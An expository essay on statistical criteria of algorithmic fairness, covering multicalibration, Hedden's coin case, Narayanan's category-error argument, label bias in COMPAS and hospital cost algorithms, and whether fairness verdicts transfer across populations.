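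The definition does not require nature to be random. Suppose it is already settled which half of the applicants will repay, but no feasible program can distinguish them from the rest. Then a score of 0.5 for everyone passes every feasible test, although every true probability is 0 or 1. This answers part of Höltgen and Williamson's criticism, since a score can be good without approximating anything true about an individual. The definition still requires a distribution over people, but picking at random from a list of named applicants is enough to provide one.

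### Pseudorandomness and selection rules

The idea of an imitation that no test can detect comes from cryptography. A string of bits is pseudorandom if no feasible test can distinguish it from coin tosses, even though a program produced it. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several exact links between cryptography and fairness, one of which concerns leaks. When an attacker learns a few bits about a secret, cryptographers ask whether a simple program could have faked those bits convincingly. If so, the leak did no harm. This is the same problem as inventing labels that pass every test with no access to the scores.

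Multicalibration is also linked to the mathematics of networks. Endre Szemerédi proved that any large, dense network can be divided into parts whose connections look random. Such a division corresponds to a predictor of connections that satisfies a strict form of multicalibration.

The strict form matters for anyone who wants to use multicalibration as a certificate. The ordinary definition has a tolerance, so a score can be badly wrong for some group at every level, as long as the group is different each time and few enough people are affected at each level. The 2023 paper's strict version requires most score levels to be right for all the groups at once. Rounding the scores to a coarser scale achieves this, but with a looser tolerance.

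The analogy with pseudorandomness also has a limit. A pseudorandom generator is a small program whose output fools every feasible test, including tests much larger than itself. Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor built out of the tests, as in all known methods, has to be larger than the tests it fools. These methods therefore can't produce one small predictor that passes every feasible test of fairness, so designers have to choose the tests first.

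Von Mises's theory has the same structure, with selection rules in place of tests. The tests compare people's labels with their own scores instead of with one overall frequency, and they apply to finite groups with a stated tolerance. Kamke's objection also applies to the tests. If they may use a list of exactly the people who will repay and another of those who will default, only a perfect predictor can pass.

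At the extreme, Dwork and colleagues' first paper allows every test that a computer can carry out in reasonable time, much as Church proposed allowing every computable selection rule. The advantage is that a bank need not name any protected groups. But most of the groups these tests pick out have no moral importance, and the tests miss groups that the records do not reveal. If a bank's files contain no trace of who is disabled, even the most powerful computer can't use them to check the scores of disabled applicants. People still have to choose what to record and which tests matter.

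This supports Derr and Williamson's claim that neither fairness nor randomness is absolute, but it does not support the further claim that fairness is an assumption. The multicalibration algorithm starts with scores that fail the tests and changes them until they pass, and no one has to assume that the labels were random relative to the groups.

### Guarantees about people not yet seen

In 2025 Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert made a more ambitious claim for these methods when they proposed that the methods could resolve the reference class problem. When two models disagree about many people, those people form a group, and the frequency of positive labels in it shows that at least one model is wrong. If one model gives our 60 people a score of 0.5 and another gives them 0.7, we can correct both scores using the observed frequency of 60 per cent. Repeating this brings the models closer together.

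Höltgen and Williamson object that no such procedure can guarantee better and better predictions about a person with a unique profile who was never in the data. Their reason is again that the mathematics relies on drawing people with replacement. The objection seems right for individuals but weaker for groups as large as our 60 people, whose frequencies a bank can check again next year.

Other work does not assume a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson cite two papers from 2025, one by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on evolving networks and one by Juan Carlos Perdomo on predicting social events. Both use an online setting, in which a forecaster scores one person, learns the label, and then scores the next. The forecaster chooses each score so that errors cannot build up, whatever the labels are.

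A crude rule shows how this is possible. It gives the first woman a score of 0.5, and each later woman a score of 1 if the woman before her repaid and 0 if she defaulted. After n women, the scores add up to 0.5 plus the number of repayers among the first n − 1, so the total differs from the number of repayers among all n by exactly 0.5. After 1,000 women, the average score is within 0.05 percentage points of the share who repaid. This holds in a recession, and even if someone hostile to the bank chooses who applies next.

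In this case, having the right average score for women is a property of the algorithm alone. But the rule is a bad way to lend money, because a woman's score doesn't depend on her own circumstances. A test that uses the scores would reveal this problem, since some of the women with a score of 1 will default.

Online multicalibration has to pass such tests too. Höltgen and Williamson reply that its calibration guarantee ensures only the correct base rate for each group named in advance. If the only groups are women and men, and 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men keep repaying, a forecaster can meet the guarantee by predicting 0.4 for every woman and 0.6 for every man. Online methods can also guarantee low regret, meaning they do almost as well as certain alternative forecasters, but those forecasters may be bad. Without some assumption about the future, nobody can say how good the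 predictions will be.

This reply is correct, but ordinary multicalibration demands just as little when the list of groups is short. The two differ in what they assume and what they give a bank. If the bank assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones, it can have a fixed predictor, which an auditor can examine before anyone is refused a loan. Without that assumption, its predictor keeps changing and the guarantee covers only the record as a whole. The bank must also learn each label before it scores the next person, but it may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

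## The views that no statistical criterion settles fairness

Unlike everyone discussed so far, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubt that Independence, Separation and Sufficiency have anything to do with fairness. Hedden thinks an algorithm can be perfectly fair in itself and still violate almost every criterion, while Narayanan thinks fairness isn't a property an algorithm can have on its own.

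### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven statistical criteria that others have proposed as conditions for fairness. To refute a criterion, one needs only a single algorithm that is clearly fair and violates it. Real cases are too controversial, so Hedden invents a case involving coins.

Each person gets a coin by lottery, and a label on the coin gives its chance of landing heads. A second lottery sends people to room A or room B. The algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

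Suppose each room ends up with 20 people:

| Room | Coins | Prediction | Expected heads | Expected tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 labelled 0.75 | Heads | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| A | 10 labelled 0.25 | Tails | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 10 labelled 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 labelled 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

The base rates are equal, since we expect ten heads in each room. Independence holds for the predictions, because half of each room gets a prediction of heads. But Separation fails, because the false positive rate is 25 per cent in room A, where the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 2.5 of the ten people whose coins land tails, and 40 per cent in room B. Sufficiency fails too, since 75 per cent of the heads predictions come true in room A and 60 per cent in room B.

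Hedden's own numbers are less symmetrical. Room A has twelve coins at 0.75 and eight at 0.125, which gives a false positive rate of 30 per cent in room A, against 40 per cent in room B. The algorithm now predicts heads for 60 per cent of room A and 50 per cent of room B, so Independence fails as well. Ten of the eleven criteria fail. Only calibration by group holds, because every score is the coin's chance of heads.

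The impossibility results depend on unequal base rates, but here the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because room A's coins are easy to predict, while room B's coins all have a chance of heads close to 0.5.

Hedden thinks no one in room B has grounds for complaint, because the algorithm ignores the rooms, it uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method can be expected to predict better. Adding prizes for people with certain scores would not change this. The claim is only about treating individuals unfairly because of the group they belong to. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, had already argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

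The second lottery fits the example badly. If it divides the 40 coins in the table at random, room A has about a 1 in 138 billion chance of getting exactly those 20. With an endless supply of people, a lottery would give both rooms the same mix of coins with probability 1, so the predictions would satisfy all three criteria in the long run, which is how Derr and Williamson define the criteria. The violation would last only if something kept sending the clear-cut coins to room A.

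This doesn't refute Hedden, whose argument needs only one possible case. Reading the labels still seems fair even if somebody sorted the coins on purpose. But a sorted coin's label is evidence of its owner's room, much as income is evidence of gender. Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from the rooms in this respect, because race and gender influence which features people have.

### Replies to the coin case

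In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a risk score rests on a different kind of evidence from a coin's label. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times. Such repeated trials are impossible with a defendant, so the developers of COMPAS used the records of thousands of other defendants.

They compare two ways to set a driver's insurance premium, one based on her own driving record and the other on the records of people who resemble her in age or gender. The second treats her as an example of a group. They think this is wrong unless something outweighs it, such as preventing a serious harm. Even then, it might be fair only if its mistakes burden different groups proportionately, and a criterion such as Separation might define what counts as proportionate.

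The difference in evidence is real, but it doesn't establish any particular criterion. Viganò and colleagues claim only that the coin case has not ruled the criteria out for predictions based on other people's data. It is also unclear why equal error rates would satisfy the driver. She objects that the insurer judged her by other people's accidents, and she could still object if the insurer were wrong about men equally often.

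Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, proposes base rate tracking, a criterion that the coin case does not rule out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, it requires differences between groups' average scores to reflect differences between their base rates. Both rooms in the table have an average score of 0.5 and an expected ten heads, so the algorithm passes. Any score that is calibrated within each group also passes, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with Separation.

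The reason is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about calibration. Let a and b again be the average scores of people with positive and negative labels. Separation makes these averages the same in both groups. If the base rates are p and q, the groups' average scores differ by (p − q)(a − b). Base rate tracking requires them to differ by p − q, so unless the base rates are equal, a − b must be 1, which means the score must be perfect.

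*Reevaluating COMPAS* finds that COMPAS departs significantly from base rate tracking, although black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at similar rates.

Eva also denies that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, describes Eva's example of an algorithm that predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores. Among drivers it rates at 5 per cent, the true risk is 3.75 per cent for the young and 2.5 per cent for the old, which disadvantages the old. Among drivers it rates at 10 per cent, the error favours the old. Eva considers the algorithm fair because the errors offset each other. Hu replies that an old driver with good credit gains nothing when the algorithm favours old drivers with bad credit.

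Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, which helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. To decide what to do, the judge also has to weigh the harm of jailing someone harmless against the harm of releasing someone dangerous. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between two groups, someone may have weighed these harms differently for each group.

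Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of unfairness, not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Hedden's coin case gives another reason for caution. The false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A, while the two rates are equal in room B, even though the rooms have the same base rate and the algorithm uses the same cut-off in both.

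Other critics object to calibration, the one criterion that Hedden doesn't reject. He defends it on the grounds that without it, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Hu answers that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The outcome occurs for 80 per cent of white people with that score, 67.5 per cent of women with it, and 70 per cent of white women aged 20 with it. The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so calibration by race doesn't settle what Emily's score means. This is the reference class problem again. It isn't visible in the coin case because the people there have no features except their room and their coin.

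Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different doubt by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we should judge both by the same standard. Suppose an employer uses an aptitude test that works like the bank's original predictor. The test satisfies Separation, but a larger share of the male applicants are capable, so 82 per cent of the men who pass do well in the job, compared with 67 per cent of the women who pass. To make a pass equally good evidence for both, the employer would have to discount every woman's result, and many people would call that discrimination. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* therefore denies that fairness requires calibration, at least where calibration fails because base rates differ.

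### The chance on the label

Hedden expects the objection that coin tosses are special, and offers a second version of the case. The outcome may be reoffending or default, and the algorithm may use any features, as long as each person with a score of x has a probability x of the outcome. If a lottery again assigns people to two rooms, the algorithm can violate the same ten criteria without being unfair to the people in either room. If there is no objective chance of the outcome, Hedden suggests using the probability that a reasonable person familiar with the algorithm would assign.

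Both versions stipulate that each person has a probability and that the algorithm reports it correctly. Höltgen and Williamson deny that people have such true probabilities. Even if we accept them, the argument depends mostly on the stipulation, as a change to room B shows.

Suppose room B holds the same coins as room A, ten at 0.75 and ten at 0.25, but the labels have worn away, so the algorithm has to guess each coin's chance of heads from faint marks. It sorts ten coins into a "probably heads" pile, which contains seven coins at 0.75 and three at 0.25, and the other ten into a "probably tails" pile with the reverse mix. The first pile should produce 7 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 6 heads and the second 4, so the algorithm gives each coin in the first pile a score of 0.6 and each coin in the second a score of 0.4.

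Room B has the same predictions, scores and expected results as the table, and the scores are still calibrated. But three people with coins at 0.75 now score 0.4, when they would have scored 0.75 in room A. They have a reasonable complaint if somebody could have cleaned the labels.

An auditor with only the scores and results can't tell the case with worn labels from the original coin case. Hedden's verdict therefore depends on the modelling assumption that the label contains everything anyone could know about the toss. People can dispute that assumption in real cases. If a bank makes more mistakes about women than about men, the cause may be that women's repayment is harder to predict, or that the bank collected the wrong details about them.

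The bank doesn't need to know anyone's true chance to investigate this, because it can collect more details and see whether its predictions improve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. If room B is the disadvantaged group, its worn labels fail this standard and the original coins pass. A failed search for better details proves less than a successful one, because there may be useful details nobody thought to record.

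If Hedden is right, Derr and Williamson have connected randomness with criteria that mostly aren't necessary for fairness. They could accept much of this, since they already call the field's view of fairness reductionist. The criterion that Hedden doesn't reject is the one closest to their later work on forecasting. A gambler who knows only people's scores and rooms can't expect to profit by betting against the scores, so the tosses are random relative to the rooms even though error rates differ between rooms. Hedden's case does contain an assumption about data, as they would expect, but that assumption is about the labels' accuracy. To conclude that the algorithm is fair, Hedden also needs the moral judgement that reading an accurate label wrongs nobody.

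### The algorithm as part of an institution

Hedden separates predictions from decisions, so on his view a predictor can be perfectly fair even if someone uses it for nefarious ends. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) rejects that separation. He argues that the question of whether algorithms can be fair has two readings. On the first, it is about the statistics of one component, which have only a tenuous connection with harm and justice. Treating it that way is "effectively a category error", the mistake of ascribing to one kind of thing a property that belongs to another. On the second, it is about the whole decision-making system, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them, so nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm.

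Andrew Selbst and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, when they warned of a "framing trap". Computer scientists draw a boundary around the algorithm because this gives them a problem they can solve mathematically. But a proof about the algorithm doesn't cover the officials who act on its results.

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a related conclusion from a review of 310 articles. They want "algorithmic fairness" to cover organisational measures as well as technical ones, because the two can interfere with each other. For instance, a law may forbid firms to record gender or ethnicity, even though the technical methods for preventing discrimination need that data.

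Hiring software is one of Narayanan's main examples. Some employers have applicants record video interviews for a program to assess, or play games such as inflating a virtual balloon without popping it. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video tool found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf greatly raised the same applicant's score.

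A hiring tool that passes half of applicants at random, using no information about them, satisfies Independence and Separation exactly in the long run. Narayanan thinks such tools still demean people, who must work out how to get past a machine. Employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely for software engineering jobs. Criteria that compare the applicants for one job can't reveal this difference between jobs.

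The other main example is detention before trial. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed, which some legal theorists object to whoever the defendant is. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents saw even short spells in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If they are right, detention based on these tools would be unjustified even if the tools had equal error rates across groups.

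The textbook that Narayanan wrote with Barocas and Hardt already takes the same view. Its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* says that whether an institution should use a system at all comes before any comparison between groups, and warns that firms can fairly easily equalise decisions without facing that question. It also describes errors that comparisons between groups are unlikely to reveal. For example, when an automated assessment for state-funded care asked whether a person had foot problems, the assessor answered no because the person was an amputee.

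### What officials do with scores

Studies of American courts support the claim that a tool's effects depend on the people who use it. Narayanan cites Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, black and white defendants gained about equally, so the statewide gap came from differences in how judges responded to the scores, not from the scores themselves.

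Judges can also treat similar recommendations differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2019 study by Albright of judges who were free to depart from recommendations based on risk scores. The judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often when the defendant was black.

Some departures from an algorithm's recommendations are improvements. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrule a score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 10 per cent of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they had information it lacked. Narayanan mentions officials who alter the information they enter into a system to get the result they consider just.

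The bank could have the same problem. Its original predictor satisfies Separation, giving a yes to 75 per cent of both the men and the women who would repay. Suppose loan officers ask only women for a guarantor, and a third of the women with a yes can't find one. Then 45 of the 60 men who would repay get a loan, but only 20 of the 40 women who would. The loans therefore violate Separation even though the predictions still satisfy it.

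This example also limits the category-error argument. Someone can apply the criteria to the bank's final decisions by counting loans instead of predictions, which covers the loan officers as well as the program. But comparing groups cannot detect a wrong done to everyone alike. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan blames the lack of procedural protections such as appeals. Even if the system had accused innocent people at the same rate in every group, those people would still have had no way to appeal.

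### Disparities as diagnostics

A disparity can be a good reason to investigate even if it doesn't prove unfairness. Narayanan's textbook treats fairness criteria as diagnostics that may point to a discriminatory system, never as constraints to satisfy. Narayanan credits campaigners with some successes of this kind. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program after it was found to be biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas.

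In 2016, journalists found that white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. The disparity probably reflects a history of residential segregation, but measuring it doesn't settle how much of that history a retailer has to correct. Narayanan thinks this should be decided through democratic politics.

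Hedden and Hellman also accept disparities as evidence of unfairness, but that evidence can mislead. A disparity can be a false alarm, as in the coin case, where the error rates differ although nobody has done anything wrong. There can also be a problem without a disparity, as in the hiring lottery, where the rates are equal and the tool is worthless. An auditor who finds false positive rates of 25 and 40 per cent therefore also needs to know, for example, whether one group's outcomes are harder to predict and what happens to people after a false positive.

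Hedden and Narayanan give similar practical advice. Hedden compares predictors to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A government could cut these drivers' income tax instead of exempting them from the charge. Similarly, a court might keep a risk score unchanged and change its bail policy. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible and that sometimes there is good reason to alter even a fair algorithm.

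They still disagree about whether the predictor's own fairness is a separate question, and each seems right about some cases. A program that lowers every woman's score because she is a woman, without evidence, wrongs her whatever the bank does with the score. But whether a higher false positive rate is a disadvantage depends on how the rating is used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a mistaken high-risk rating harms someone whom the court then jails, but may help someone to whom it offers beneficial services.

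Derr and Williamson's equivalence concerns frequencies in a sequence of labels or predictions, so for Narayanan it belongs to the first reading of the question. On that view, it makes little difference to justice whether we call the frequencies fair or random, or treat them as an assumption or a requirement. Derr and Williamson say that someone has to choose the criterion and the groups on ethical grounds, and Narayanan's argument adds the question of who may choose. If the choice is political, a bank's analysts don't gain the authority to make it by writing it down as a modelling assumption.

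## Whether a fairness verdict survives other labels and other populations

If fairness were a property of the algorithm alone, a verdict on whether a predictor is fair would change only if the predictor changed. We can test this by keeping the predictor fixed and changing only our assumptions about what the labels record or which people we apply it to.

### A quality and its record

A bank wants to know whether applicants are able and willing to repay, but its files contain something slightly different, such as whether a payment reached the right account within 90 days. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this gap formally, calling the qualities that matter for a decision the construct space and the recorded details the observed space. A college, for example, may want students with grit but have only their answers to a questionnaire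 about grit.

Nobody can look into the construct space, so any claim about it needs an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposed ones:

- "What you see is what you get": the records are faithful. People who are close in the quality are about equally close in the records.
- "We're all equal": the groups are alike underneath. The quality is distributed in nearly the same way in every group, whatever the records show.

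Each assumption justifies a different procedure. If the records are accurate, a college that treats applicants with similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly, which is how Friedler and colleagues define fairness. If the groups are alike, a college avoids discrimination by giving every group the same distribution of decisions. Either procedure goes wrong when only the other assumption is true. When test scores understate one group's ability, a college that relies on them underrates that group too. When the scores are accurate and the groups differ, equal admission rates mean that some applicants lose places to less able members of another group.

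"We're all equal" comes closest in this debate to fairness as Derr and Williamson describe it, because it assumes that a quality is random relative to the groups. But this is an assumption about the quality, while Independence is a requirement that someone then places on the predictions. A college can also adopt "we're all equal" without believing it. Friedler and colleagues allow for people who think the groups differ only because of circumstances, such as the local school, that a college should ignore. These people adopt "we're all equal" as a moral requirement, though it has the mathematical form of an assumption.

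The bank's original test, in which Separation held exactly, shows how much can depend on the choice. According to the records, 60 men and 40 women repaid. Suppose the records are right about the men, but 20 of the women listed as defaulters did repay, perhaps through an account in a husband's name. Then 60 people in each group repaid. The effect on Separation depends on which women the records got wrong:

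| Assumption about the records | Yes among women who repaid | Yes among women who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| 20 errors, 5 of them about women with a yes | 35 of 60 (58%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| 20 errors, 15 of them about women with a yes | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The men's rates are 75 and 25 per cent throughout, so Separation fails in both of the lower rows. It would also fail for any other pattern of 20 errors, because Separation implies Independence when base rates are equal, and the bank approved 55 men but only 45 women. The verdict on Separation has changed although every prediction is the same. The verdict on Independence can't change in this way, because Independence is defined without labels.

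### Costs and illness

Hospitals in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software does not use race. The hospital system in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

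The software's label was a patient's medical costs in the coming year. By that label, the scores roughly satisfied Sufficiency, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The same scores were far from fair when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a program that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care and to Black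 patients' relations with doctors. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared, which raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A count of diagnoses also depends on what gets recorded, so it may miss conditions in someone who rarely sees a doctor. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings support the finding. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

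The researchers then trained three predictors on the same kind of data, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label had a smaller effect on the usual measures of performance. For example, the highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs under the cost predictor and 12.1 per cent under the predictor of chronic conditions.

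The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The designers could have repaired this fault without a new fairness method.

Designers can also change a label by measuring the same quantity but moving the threshold that divides positive from negative. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) studied a data set from a 1994 US census survey that more than 300 papers on fairness had used. Its label records whether a person earned more than $50,000. About 12 per cent of Black people and 11 per cent of women earned that much, so a program that predicted "no" for everyone would be right about almost nine in ten members of either group. A standard model was 85 per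 cent accurate overall, but 91.4 per cent accurate for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women. Such higher accuracy is unusual for groups that have suffered discrimination.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with exact incomes and trained models for thresholds from about $6,000 to $70,000. The gaps between groups varied substantially with the threshold, and equalising the rates of positive predictions reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had thus measured the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness at only one, rather extreme threshold.

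### Arrests and offences

ProPublica's critics relied on arrest records when they called COMPAS calibrated, but police don't arrest everyone who commits an offence. According to surveys, White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate how many undetected reoffenders it would take to overturn a fairness finding. For simplicity, they assume that the records of black defendants are correct and that there are no false arrests. Their figure therefore measures how much more often white reoffenders escape arrest than black ones.

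If 4 per cent of white defendants were undetected reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a calibration test, depending on which defendants they were. At 7 per cent, it might fail regardless of who they were. In another test, which compares reoffending at each score level, COMPAS would fail with as few as 20 undetected reoffenders if they all had a score of 8.

A predictor can also fail a fairness test on the recorded labels but pass it on the true ones. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If only 3 per cent of the white offenders had reoffended without being caught, the score could be calibrated for reoffending. With enough undetected reoffenders, it might underestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending.

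In the COMPAS data, black and white defendants would have equal base rates if 12 per cent of the white defendants were undetected reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues find that, under most assumptions about who these people were, the gaps in error rates would then grow. Among white defendants known to have reoffended, 48 per cent had a low-risk rating. This recorded false negative rate is already higher than the rate for black defendants, and the true rate is higher still if more than 48 per cent of the undetected reoffenders were also rated low-risk. As with the bank's 20 women, no pattern of label errors makes both error rates equal across groups.

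The verdict that COMPAS is calibrated holds for arrests, and extending it to offences requires an assumption about how likely the police are to arrest offenders in each group. COMPAS's designers could not have avoided this assumption by choosing a different outcome from the court's records, because no court has a list of undetected offences. Surveys that ask people about their own offending might narrow the range of plausible assumptions.

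### When fairness raises accuracy

Label errors can also create an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women repay, but the bank's records wrongly list 20 of the women who repay as defaulters. A predictor that reproduces the records approves 50 men and 30 women. It is 100 per cent accurate according to the records, but it is wrong about 20 of the 200 people, so its true accuracy is 90 per cent. A predictor that also approves those 20 women satisfies Independence and is always right, but its accuracy according to the records is only 90 per cent.

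Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation, since real data rarely come with the true labels. They treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as the true labels, resampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate, and then added label errors that depended on group. Fairer predictors were less accurate when measured against the erroneous labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

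Wick and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the assumption that the groups are alike. When they left the base rates unequal, fairness lowered accuracy even against the original labels when the added errors were small, and raised it only once the errors were large enough. Fairness also does not improve accuracy automatically. If our bank reached 50 approvals for women by picking 20 at random from the 70 with a recorded default, it would find about six of the real repayers and approve about 14 defaulters. True accuracy would fall to about 86 per cent. The bank gains accuracy only if its predictor ranks the women wrongly recorded as defaulting above those who really defaulted.

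*ABCFair* (2024) later tested the idea by comparing fairness methods on a school data set that has both a real biased label and a real unbiased label for each pupil. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when evaluated on those labels, but on the unbiased labels the fairer models were also more accurate. The methods that had looked best under the usual evaluation on biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

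*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) gives a causal explanation of the trade-off and proposes transforming the data to approximate an imagined fair world before training a model. Someone has to specify that world. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, show that many fairness methods implicitly assume something about it, namely that bias never changes the order of people within a group. A bank that simply lowers the cut-off for women makes this assumption, because the women it adds are the next ones in its existing ranking.

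Their example of a failure is a program that screens CVs and favours men. It ranks a man whose CV refers to him as "he" above an equally good man who writes "I", because it recognises the first more easily as a man. Changing the cut-off for men can't correct this, and an auditor who compares men with women wouldn't notice it.

### One rule in two towns

In the next example, the labels are correct but the people change. A bank approves every applicant who earns more than €30,000 and refuses the rest. It has branches in two invented towns, Norton and Sutton, and 100 men and 100 women apply in each. Many of the women in Sutton work part-time at a packing plant.

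| Town | Men above €30,000 | Women above €30,000 | Women above €25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Sutton | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Both towns | 120 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

The bank's rule satisfies Independence exactly in Norton. In Sutton the bank approves men twice as often as women, which falls far short of the 80 per cent rule. The bank's rule is a single line of code, and no error in it explains the difference.

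The bank could lower the threshold for women to €25,000. It would then approve 120 men and 120 women, and Independence would hold for the bank as a whole. But Independence would fail in both towns, because the bank would favour women in Norton and men in Sutton. The bank's claim to be fair is incomplete until the bank says whether it measures fairness within each town or overall.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which a verdict carries over from one place to another:

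- The gap that Independence measures stays the same if, within each group, the details the predictor uses have the same distribution in both places.
- The gap that Separation measures stays the same if this is true among people with the same group and the same label.
- The error rate among people with the same details stays the same if those details go with the same frequency of positive labels in both places.

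Sutton does not meet the condition for Independence because its women have lower incomes. If Sutton had three times as many female applicants as Norton but the same spread of incomes, 60 per cent of those women would get a loan and the verdict would carry over. These conditions are modelling assumptions. A bank that wants to rely on a test from Norton when it opens a branch in Sutton has to assume that one of them holds or run the test again.

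### From state to state and hospital to hospital

Ding and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on real populations. Using a 2018 census survey with records of about 1.66 million workers, they trained a model in one US state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in positive predictions both varied widely between states, and either could rise or fall. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to close the gap in the training state, it could reappear in other states.

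The loss of accuracy from equalising the rates also varied, from less than 1 per cent in some states to close to 5 per cent in others. The results also depended on whether the researchers treated the country as one population. A single national model gave positive predictions to White people 17.7 percentage points more often than to Black people. Adjusting its cut-offs reduced the gap to 0.3 points, with an accuracy of 79.2 per cent. Separate models and adjustments for each state produced an overall gap of about the same size, but slightly in favour of Black people, with an accuracy of 80.2 per cent.

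Fairness varied less over time than between states. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year to 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, and a model adjusted to satisfy Independence in 2014 still satisfied it four years later. Ding and colleagues don't explain why, but the conditions for carrying over a verdict suggest that this is because Independence depends on people's details and not on their labels. As wages rise, more people with the same job and education earn over $50,000, so an old model makes more mistakes. Its predictions for each racial group stay the same as long as the group's jobs and education do, and those change slowly over four years but differ a good deal between states.

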